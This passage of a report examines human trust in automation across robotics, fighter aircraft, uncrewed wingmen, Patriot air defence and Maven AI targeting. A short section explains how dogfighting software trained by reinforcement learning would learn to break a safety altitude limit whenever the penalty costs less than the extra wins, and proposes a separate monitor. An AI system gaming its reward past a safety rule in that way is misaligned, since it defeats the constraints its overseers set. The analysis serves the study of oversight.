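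Three of the steps can each be done by only one team member. The operator must recognize the hose and check the grasp, and the robot must keep its balance, because the signal delay is too long for a person to control balance remotely. The engineers therefore concluded that walking had to be very reliable, since nobody could take over. Either member can position the hand, with or without the other's help.

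Suppose the robot positions its hand correctly 80% of the time and the operator 85% of the time (both figures are invented). A designer who gives each step to the better performer will choose the operator and get 85%. When the robot tries first and the operator takes over after a failure, the team succeeds 97% of the time if their failures are unrelated. If the operator can rescue only half of the robot's failures, the team succeeds 90% of the time. Both gains depend on someone checking the grasp (the last row of the table), because otherwise nobody would know that a second attempt was needed.

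### The Atlas robot in the DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA, a US military research agency, ran the Robotics Challenge from 2013 to 2015 to encourage people to develop disaster-response robots. Johnson's employer, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), entered a system based on coactive design.

In the first round, a simulation, a remote operator had to get an Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics, to cross rough ground, attach a hose and turn on a valve, and drive a car. The organizers delayed communication by at least half a second and rewarded teams for sending less data, partly to encourage autonomy. IHMC sent more data so that the operator could take part, and accepted the penalty. It came first of 26 teams with 52 of 60 points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and MIT with 34.

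The team first tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose with a script, a recorded sequence of movements. The script kept failing because the robot couldn't check its grasp and the operator had no chance to do so. The engineers then let the operator watch the script one step at a time, but any failure still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could preview each movement and change, repeat or skip it.

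Johnson and colleagues reported that the team used 50 scripts in the five competition runs of the hose task, and that half of the scripts ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm, which turned red when the real arm couldn't reach the chosen position. The other 1% used direct control of single joints, and without that option the team would have failed three of the five runs. A designer who looked only at how often operators used each control would probably have removed the single-joint control.

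IHMC came second in the Trials in December 2013, where teams used physical robots. According to the Pensacola radio station WUWF, it scored highest of the seven teams using an Atlas. It came second again in the Finals in June 2015. Its robot fell twice on the first day and completed seven of the eight tasks. On the second day, it completed all eight in 50 minutes and 26 seconds.

The other Atlas teams had the same robot as IHMC, so better hardware can't explain IHMC's lead over them. But the teams also differed in programmers, practice and luck, and nobody assigned some to use coactive design and others not to. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) lists several other causes of success. The team built its software so that one part could fail and restart without bringing down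 the robot. Before the Finals, it practiced several times a day for a couple of weeks. A co-pilot read from a checklist of past mistakes and stopped the operator from repeating them.

A rival team's account further weakens the case for coactive design. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, found that the top Atlas teams divided the work in much the same way. Operators pointed out objects and corrected footsteps, while the robots planned their steps and kept their balance. If other teams reached this division without coactive design, the method can't account for much of the difference between the teams. Atkeson and colleagues also found that all of the top six teams in the Finals made major operator errors, which led to falls, long delays or failed tasks. They concluded that improving the interaction between people and robots was the most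 cost-effective way to improve performance.

The record therefore supports the aim of coactive design better than the method. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. They recommended it as a repeatable way to find such features, but a contest between whole teams doesn't test whether it is one.

### Can team members be studied one at a time?

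Lawless argues more generally that teammates are state-dependent, meaning that each one's condition and behavior depend on those of the others. If so, data from people and machines tested alone, or treated as independent, won't show what makes a team work. He has compared this dependence to quantum entanglement, in which measurements of the separate particles don't fully describe the pair.

Suppose an operator and a robot each detect 80% of trapped victims. Together they will miss 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they always miss the same people. Testing them separately would not reveal this difference, because their individual scores are the same in both cases.

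But a researcher can analyze this example without new physics, by counting how often both teammates miss the same victim and using ordinary statistics for related events. The hose task is similar, since the value of a second attempt depends on whether the operator succeeds where the robot has failed. Lawless's stronger claim, that teams need a mathematics of their own, is harder to assess because that mathematics doesn't yet exist in a form a designer could use. Until it does, the idea is a good reason to test whole teams, but an engineer can't use it to choose which team to build.

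### Artificial trust

People have to assess the machines they work with, and a machine that assigns tasks must also assess the people. In *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024) used "artificial trust" for a machine's belief about how far it can rely on a teammate for a particular task. They divided it into competence (whether the teammate can do the task) and willingness (whether they will do it). Willingness may depend on the teammate's preferences, the effort the task takes, or which task is closer.

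Suppose a rescuer and a robot must carry a victim out and clear a doorway at the same time. The rescuer succeeds 90% of the time at carrying and 80% at clearing, while the robot succeeds 70% of the time at carrying and 75% at clearing. The rescuer is better at both tasks but can do only one. If she carries and the robot clears, they complete 1.65 tasks on average, compared with 1.5 if they swap.

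Now suppose there is only a 60% chance that she will carry if asked, because she thinks the doorway is more urgent, and a 95% chance that she will clear. The first arrangement then completes 1.29 tasks on average and the second 1.46, so the robot should do the carrying. (The invented numbers treat willingness and competence as independent.)

Centeio Jorge and colleagues proposed an experiment to test whether using willingness in this way helps. People would play two simulated rescue missions with a software agent that ignored their preferences, used them, or used them and also explained the plan in advance. They reported no results. They also noted that a machine can observe whether a person did a task but has no ground truth for checking its estimate of that person's trustworthiness, a problem that better data may not solve. They therefore proposed judging such systems by team performance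 and by people's satisfaction and trust. These measures can conflict, for example when a person prefers the task they do worse.

### Learning how reliable an adviser is

A person can also help with a decision that the machine still makes. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) presents a POMDP whose hidden state includes the reliability of an outside adviser. This planner estimates how much the machine should trust the person, unlike the table-clearing robot's trust-POMDP, which estimated a person's trust in the machine.

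In their model, an adviser suggests an action with a probability proportional to e^(λ*Q*), where *Q* is the action's long-term value and λ measures the adviser's quality. An adviser with λ = 0 suggests actions at random. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3 points, an adviser with λ = 1 suggests the best action 67% of the time and the worst 9% of the time, and one with λ = 5 almost always suggests the best.

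The machine infers λ from the adviser's suggestions. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to λ being 0 or 1 and is given the value of each action. The probability that λ is 1 then falls from 50% to 21% if the adviser suggests the worst action, and rises to 67% if the adviser suggests the best. Usually the machine also has to estimate the true situation, so each suggestion changes its estimates of both the situation and the adviser's λ.

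Asmar and Kochenderfer also let the machine decide when to ask for advice. In one test, it had to catch a moving target on a grid, and each request took up a turn. The table gives the average score per chase, with the number of requests in parentheses. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Simulated adviser | Machine never asks | Machine assumes a good adviser (λ = 5) | Machine learns the adviser's quality |
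|---|---|---|---|
| Random (λ = 0) | −10.8 | −15.0 (21.6) | −11.3 (0.3) |
| Weak (λ = 1) | −10.8 | −11.7 (9.2) | −11.0 (5.3) |
| Good (λ = 5) | −10.8 | −7.3 (3.5) | −7.4 (3.2) |

The learning machine got nearly all the benefit of a good adviser and soon stopped querying one that gave random advice. With a weak adviser, it did slightly worse than a machine that never queried, because testing the adviser lowered its performance more than the advice raised it.

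An adviser may also get tired or lose sight of the target. One version of the machine assumed a 5% chance at every step that the adviser's quality had changed. It adapted faster when the advice got worse, but its estimate of the adviser's quality kept drifting back toward average, even when nothing had changed.

In a second test, each request for advice lowered the score by one point, and the learning machine never requested any, however good the adviser was. A machine that assumed its adviser was good scored 11.8 with an excellent one, compared with 10.2 for a machine working without advice. Asmar and Kochenderfer described the learning machine's behavior as rational given its initial beliefs, but a machine that never requests advice can't learn that those beliefs are too pessimistic.

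All the advisers were simulated. Real advisers may repeat the same mistake, or give worse advice when the machine keeps interrupting them. In another test, the adviser followed a simple rule and didn't fit the model. The machine still benefited, which is encouraging, but the rule gave roughly correct hints.

### Assigning each task to the better performer

The simplest alternative to all these methods is to give each task to whoever does it better, as in a literal reading of the Fitts list. Johnson and colleagues quoted the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon's remark that such assignment, "if taken literally", eliminates problems of coordination. In practice, the problems remain and the designer fails to plan for them. In the examples above, the rule would give the rescuer two jobs at once, leave the robot idle, and give the hose team no second attempt.

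The rule is adequate when steps don't affect one another, each member has time for its share, and help would take more effort than it is worth. It is also easy to apply, since it needs only one score per member for each task. Supporting several arrangements means building and testing more controls, although IHMC avoided some of that work by leaving hose recognition to the operator instead of trying to automate it.

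Supporting a robot this closely also takes several people. In the Finals, IHMC had four people in its control room for one robot: an operator, the co-pilot and two planners. Atkeson and colleagues reported that operators needed months of practice to supervise the contest's robots and still made mistakes. A rescue service might accept these demands for a single robot entering a damaged reactor, but it could not staff a large fleet the same way.

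## Fighter pilots and autonomous aircraft

Unlike the four people who supervised IHMC's one slow robot, a fighter pilot often flies alone and has only seconds to act. Pilots have flown undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lost track of which way was up or passed out under high acceleration. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on the F-16 takes control when such a crash is imminent, pulls the aircraft up, and returns control to the pilot.

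### Why the system waits

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes three rules behind the system's design. In order of priority, the system must not harm the pilot or the aircraft, must not interfere with the mission, and must prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions can sensibly rank last among the design priorities of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) because pilots can turn it off. Auto-GCAS was meant to prevent up to 98% of past ground collisions. Suppose a version that steps in early can prevent 98% but annoys so many pilots that it is off on 30% of flights. It would then prevent only about 69%. A version that waits longer and prevents 90% would do better if everyone left it on.

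To find out how long the system should wait, the developers had pilots fly toward terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. An automatic pull-up after the comfort limit would not bother them. The nuisance budget is the time between that limit and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground.

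If the time budget were 1.5 seconds, for example, any allowance for errors in the system's altitude or terrain data would have to fit within it. Earlier designs used height above the ground instead. But in 1.5 seconds an aircraft covers 225 meters at 150 meters per second and 375 meters at 250 meters per second, so a distance that suits one speed will be wrong at another.

Earlier systems also only warned the pilot. They were prone to false alarms, and a warning can't help someone who is unconscious.

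### How pilots came to trust it

Pilots fiercely resisted Auto-GCAS at first, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from ASASI, an Australian society of air safety investigators. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who had extensive experience with the system and found that they trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also trusted it because it was reliable in flight tests and because its maneuver, a wings-level pull-up at five times the force of gravity, matched their training. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as the danger grows, so pilots aren't surprised when the system activates.

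A squadron pilot may never see Auto-GCAS activate and has to rely more on other people's accounts. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots in the first year of a field study. The pilots generally trusted the system, partly because they knew it had saved lives. They also didn't think an activation hurt a pilot's reputation, which could otherwise have been a reason to turn the system off.

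The first credited save was over Syria, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. In 2016 the system recovered the jet of an allied pilot who had lost consciousness in training, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* counted four pilots saved. Such cases are persuasive because an unconscious pilot could not have recovered the jet alone. But a count of saves leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it doesn't measure reliability. The interviews show that pilots considered false alarms important, but not how much a single nuisance activation lowers trust.

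Pilots could also trust Auto-GCAS too much. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots who expected a rescue might fly more aggressively, and that the arrows could help them do so by showing how close they were to the limit. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had before, but Ho and colleagues' interviews suggested that the arrows could change how pilots fly.

### Air Combat Evolution

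Auto-GCAS flies the aircraft for a few seconds, but DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program let software fly whole dogfights, in which aircraft maneuver within sight of each other. The pilot becomes a mission commander who attends to the wider battle. According to *Automating Flight Control* (Leonida, 2021), the goal was to increase trust in combat autonomy. More trust helps only if pilots start with too little.

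Engineers can train a dogfighting policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The state includes the position, speed and direction of both aircraft, and the actions are movements of the controls. As a reward, the software might gain a point for every second the opponent is in its gun range and lose a point for every second it is in the opponent's. The software improves its policy over many simulated fights, often against copies of itself.

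Engineers can add safety rules, such as a minimum altitude, by subtracting points for violations, but training may still favor an occasional violation. Suppose a win earns 1 point, breaking the altitude limit loses 10, and a steep dive raises the chance of winning from 50% to 65% with a 1% risk of going too low. On average, the dive gains 0.15 points from extra wins and loses 0.10 in penalties, so the software will learn to dive. A separate monitor can prevent this by checking every command and replacing any that would break the limit, whatever the reward. Auto-GCAS does much the same for a human pilot.

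DARPA held a simulated contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, in August 2020. Software from Heron Systems finished first among eight teams and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five fights. The software received exact data on the opponent's position, which a real aircraft would have to estimate from its sensors. It also made head-on gun attacks that pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision. The result showed skill in a simulator but provided no evidence of trust, because the pilot fought against the software and never had to rely on it.

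In December 2022, software from the program flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, over Edwards Air Force Base in California, as DefenseScoop noted in *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools*. DARPA announced in 2024 that the X-62A had dogfought a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off but never needed to during the dogfights. This was stronger evidence than the simulation because a real aircraft was at risk. Still, a safety pilot may leave the software on while watching it closely and trusting it little.

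There were also only 21 test flights by DARPA's count, during which engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Even if the software had stayed the same, 21 flights without an accident would rule out only accident rates above about 13% per flight, with 95% confidence.

### Measuring trust in flight

Pilots can't fill in a questionnaire during a dogfight, so Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, looked for signs of trust that they could record in flight. Nine pilots each flew nine short scenarios in a real aircraft. They worked on a mission-management task while monitoring autonomous software that controlled the aircraft in a dogfight.

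The researchers recorded how often pilots took back control, how much they visually monitored the agent, and how heavy their mental workload was. Comparisons with conventional trust ratings supported using these measures as indicators of trust. But each measure can also be affected by things other than trust. For example, a pilot may stop watching the agent because the other task takes all her attention.

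Highland and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low. To find out, researchers would have to compare the pilots' takeovers with the agent's mistakes, for example by planting errors at known moments.

Such measurements can also help pilots monitor the software. In the same DARPA program, SoarTech tested a display that showed pilots how trustworthy the AI was, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested what they called an attention calibration system during live combat maneuvers. Pilots using it did better at their non-flying tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The agents only appeared to be flying the aircraft, so the experiment can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. The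 better performance and lower workload are stronger arguments for the system than the extra trust.

### Uncrewed wingmen

The Air Force is now testing uncrewed aircraft, known as collaborative combat aircraft, designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. The first two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury.

A human operator decides on every weapon release, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. In the same announcement, General Dale White said the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible, but how much the person decides depends on the parameters. The software has little choice if it is ordered to fire at one particular aircraft, but it would have most of the choice if ordered to fire at any hostile aircraft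 in an area. Even with the narrow order, the person may be relying on the software's identification of the target.

Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate one of these aircraft, expects that software could one day handle everything from engine start to the return flight except choosing targets and using weapons. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) described standing by to override the software on live flights. On the first flight, the aircraft only had to hold its speed and altitude inside a marked area. When it made an inappropriate turn, Search ordered it onto a preplanned heading to reduce the risk of a collision.

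The number of aircraft that one person can direct depends on the work. Search put the number at one for someone landing a jet with a joystick and potentially hundreds for someone managing patrols in fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might be able to give an order only once every five minutes. If each uncrewed aircraft needs 20 seconds of attention in that time, a pilot who can spare half her attention could direct seven, while a pilot with only 20 seconds to spare could direct one. These invented figures are optimistic because they assume that the aircraft never need attention at the same moment.

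One unreliable aircraft can also draw a pilot's attention away from the others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment led by Joseph Lyons in which fighter pilots worked with several drones, one of them unreliable. That drone increased the pilots' workload but didn't lower their trust in the others. Lyons cautioned that the result needed replication.

When one drone malfunctions, a pilot can sensibly keep trusting the others if the cause is a broken sensor, but not if it is a software fault they all share. According to Search, all variants of the Air Force's aircraft share an autonomy core, so a pilot who sees one make a strange turn may have good reason to watch the others.

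### Testing in late 2026

In summer 2026, the uncrewed aircraft first flew beside crewed fighters, but the fighter pilots didn't control them. In early October, an F-22 pilot gave high-level orders to a single YFQ-44A, whose software worked out the maneuvers and carried out simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) lists the kinds of orders an F-22 pilot had given an older drone: perform a maneuver, change a waypoint, patrol an area, or engage a simulated threat.

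In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that several of the aircraft had flown together using Shield AI's Hivemind software and practiced tactics against opponents beyond visual range. A YFQ-44A had fired a missile at a digital target in July, and a YFQ-42A had done the same from its internal weapons bay by December 1, as Stassis wrote in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

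Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* that the Air Force had chosen Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida, for the first large-scale test of its fighter drones with crewed aircraft. In December, Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reported that four uncrewed aircraft were taking part in their largest evaluations so far.

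Members of the Experimental Operations Unit, which develops ways to use the aircraft in combat, ran an entire exercise with the YFQ-44A rather than leaving it to test pilots, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. They are closer to the eventual users than test pilots are, so their difficulties are better evidence of how squadrons will manage. But neither these flights nor the missile tests involved combat.

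### Doctrine, training and permissions

In September, Tucker (2026) wrote in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force needed new doctrine, training and permissions. Search had made a detailed proposal at the start of that month. Existing manuals treat unexpected behavior as a malfunction. But a trained agent may act unexpectedly because it has found a better solution, so an operator who rejects all unexpected behavior loses much of the benefit of autonomy.

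The proposal is a single manual for supervising agents in any aircraft. It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software, which can differ greatly from how hard they are for people. In Search's example, part of a rectangular patrol area becomes unavailable. A human pilot would hardly notice, but an agent might start cutting the corner to cover more ground. Simulators could help map how reliable the agent is at each task. The manual would also rate a task as riskier when the operator had little time to give orders.

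Such a map would be a transparency cue that helps operators decide when to override. Suppose that letting a good surprising move continue gains 1 point, while letting a bad one continue loses 100 points near other aircraft but only 2 in empty sky. The operator should then override if the chance that the move is bad is above about 1% near other aircraft, or above 33% in empty sky. Search's override on the first flight fits this reasoning, since the concern was a collision.

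The permissions are harder to settle. Search opposed putting such limits into the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which is too general for them, and wanted combat crews to have the final say on classifying risks. Others want people to step back further. At a September conference, Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the weapons maker Epirus, described a path for counter-drone defenses in which humans move from being "in the loop" to starting the process and then staying outside it. Barrett (2026) reported in *'It's not science fiction'* Hiatt's argument that trust is crucial when crews have only seconds to respond. Epirus sells such defenses, so it gains if crews trust them.

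### Is trust what is missing?

One reason to raise pilots' trust in autonomous aircraft is to reduce their workload. In a 2022 report for the Mitchell Institute, former F-16 pilot Heather Penney argued that pilots must be able to depend on their drone wingmen without being overwhelmed by directing them. A pilot who checks a drone's every turn might be better off without it. Stephen Losey (2022), in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*, also described Penney's call to involve operators early in development. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is a good precedent because pilots resisted it before it went on to save lives.

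But Auto-GCAS does one narrow job, and its developers worked on it for decades before most pilots had to depend on it, while the uncrewed aircraft have many jobs and their software is still changing. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors occur on fewer than one flight in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 flights without a serious error, all with essentially the same software. Simulation can supply many more trials, but Search pointed out that even an agent with thousands of years of perfect training data could fail because of a bug in its latest update.

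Cropsey, an Air Force official, also urges caution in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, arguing that when the Air Force restricts AI to narrow uses, operators still have a good idea of what the results should look like and can check them. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, similarly recommends starting with tedious, low-complexity tasks.

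Caution seems the better default with autonomous aircraft until they have a longer record, although in combat it may keep pilots from using what the aircraft do well. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, considers simulations and exercises the key to building operators' trust, as Stassis (2026) reported in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*. Exercises can also show where operators shouldn't trust the software, if the organizers include situations in which it is likely to fail. When an operator overrides the software, the organizers could later rerun the situation in a simulator to estimate whether the operator was right to step in.

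## Air defense and targeting: Patriot in 2003 and Maven in 2026

US Army crews have used Patriot, a highly automated air defense system, in war since 1991. Its software classifies the aircraft and missiles that its radar tracks and can launch missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two incidents, a battery locked on to an American F-16, according to SpaceNews.

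### Approval and veto

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who hesitates therefore spares the target in semi-automatic mode but may let the system destroy it in automatic mode.

In *Patriot Wars*, the Army psychologist John Hawley (2017) traced Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the traffic is heavier and harder to identify. Hawley called its rules for engaging targets "brittle", meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode.

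That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to manage each step. There were stories of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no losses, and the Army became very confident in the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people responsible for Patriot's development and training.

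### The Tornado

On the night of March 22, 2003, a Patriot crew fired on a Tornado that was descending toward its base in Kuwait. Their display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic identification request and got no answer, and the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry, which found a long list of contributory factors:

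- The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world and was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of other air traffic.
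- The Army trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and gave them little practice in recognizing false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The inquiry also criticized the classification rules and the training for covering generic threats instead of those known to exist in Iraq. Some invented figures show why the actual threat matters. Suppose that one friendly flight in a hundred has faulty identification equipment, and that one in a hundred of those descends like a missile. Over 20,000 flights, two friendly aircraft will appear as missiles. The missile symbol is then right 99% of the time if the enemy fires 200 real missiles, but always wrong if it fires none, even though the software is the same.

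US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had full authority to hold fire, but in practice the software's classification determined their decision. They had little other evidence except an unanswered identification request, which the software had already counted as a sign of a missile.

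### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In principle, a launch now needed a person's approval, instead of going ahead unless someone vetoed it.

In Hawley's account, radar interference then produced a track for a nonexistent ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for a possible shot and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found the F/A-18.

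The official inquiry instead found that operators at two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet for an incoming missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Agreement among three posts is weak protection if they depend on the same radar data or software. If Hawley is right, the failure of control went further, because the director gave the order that caused the launch without intending to fire.

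An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the director for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight and thought the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

### What Patriot crews had reason to trust

Hawley, who led the Army Research Laboratory's later study of the incidents, blamed the Army for trusting the system naively and preparing crews badly to supervise it. The Army emphasized rote drills and certified crews quickly, so they had little experience of cases where the software was wrong. A general had asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at that kind of monitoring. He wrote that an automated system with a badly trained crew becomes a "de facto fully automated system", even if the rules require human control.

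The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of the training. According to MIT Technology Review, the board found that crews had learned to trust the software and that the largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. It also called Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success", with eight and possibly nine Iraqi missiles shot down. By Hawley's count, two of 11 engagements hit allied aircraft.

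The crews therefore had some basis for their trust, since they had good evidence that Patriot could hit missiles, but they had much less evidence that it could tell missiles from aircraft. This is a failure of what Lee and See called specificity, because the crews extended their trust in one function to another.

*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns and three other cases to argue that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents. The overly broad missile definition supports this argument, because even a better-trained crew could not have rewritten it during the war.

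After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them. The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught operators how to question a classification. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that the same kinds of errors still occurred in tests. He did not oppose automation, and thought operators who insisted on approving every shot could be overwhelmed by a mass missile attack.

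### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, works at an earlier stage than Patriot, helping planners decide what to attack but not firing anything itself. US forces used it in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. A Washington Post story of March 11, printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), reported that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it also identified the best-placed unit to strike and proposed munitions.

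*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first figure works out to one target every 86 seconds, but planners had longer than that to review each target because they had spent thousands of hours building the lists before the war. A Patriot crew had one minute because a missile seemed to be coming, whereas the planners' deadline depended on when their own side chose to attack and how many targets it wanted to hit.

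Reports differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, wrote that it scanned and summarized documents, and that language models were far from being able to make targeting decisions.

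### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a strike destroyed an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths, while a UN mission later reported 157. Satellite images show that the school was once part of a naval base, but that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and it later had its own entrances and a play area. A US official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault. Outdated data is the likely cause. The Post's sources said the building was on a US target list, and one said it was listed as a factory.

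Much of what the public knows about the role of software comes from unnamed sources:

- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarized.
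- Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

It is still unknown who approved the target, or whether anyone relied on Maven's recommendation instead of making a check they would otherwise have made. Lawmakers told reporters that the general conducting the Pentagon's inquiry submitted a first version in April, but that Central Command then held on to it, according to Egypt Independent. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, when retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. That would be consistent with US procedure, which requires legal review and a commander's approval, but a person making such a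 decision can still rely on a machine's recommendation.

Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts for failing to notice the new walls or record public information about the school that an internet search could have found. A former defense official told the Post that the site was probably on target lists long before the war. If so, Maven repeated an old human mistake. It could still have made the mistake harder to catch if reviewers assumed that a recommendation from new software meant someone had checked the site recently.

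If CNN's sources are right, the platform also provided a transparency cue, a warning that people overrode. This would be closer to haste than to automation bias, since they ignored the software rather than trusting it.

Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, according to a September 22 Bloomberg report summarized in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). A hurried user is less likely to skip a check that comes before the recommendation. Rechecking only the old entries could also save analysts time. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 targets rest on old intelligence and that a proper check takes an analyst two hours. Rechecking those 50 would take 100 hours, compared with 2,000 for the whole list. But software can flag an old entry only if its date is recorded correctly, and nobody has published evidence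 on how well the new version works.

### The Chinese ship

CNN reported on September 18 that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. According to CNN's four anonymous sources, an analyst had used an AI chatbot that misidentified the ship's cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. Officials discovered the error and called off the operation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) quotes one source as saying the report "almost started a war". Military aircraft were already in the air, according to Keating.

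Other outlets' reports, including *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), repeated CNN's story and so do not independently confirm it. Central Command did not immediately comment. CNN did not report what the ship was carrying, how the analyst had used the chatbot, or how officials found the mistake.

Keating thought the incident looked like a textbook case of automation bias. It may be one, but the label fits only if the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without an adequate check, and the published accounts don't establish that. The cargo may also have been hard for anyone to identify. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts had always failed to question their sources. She said AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the information came from.

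The incident also supports human review, because somebody caught the error before the boarding. Unlike the Tornado crew, the officials had time to look for other evidence.

### An experiment in nine countries

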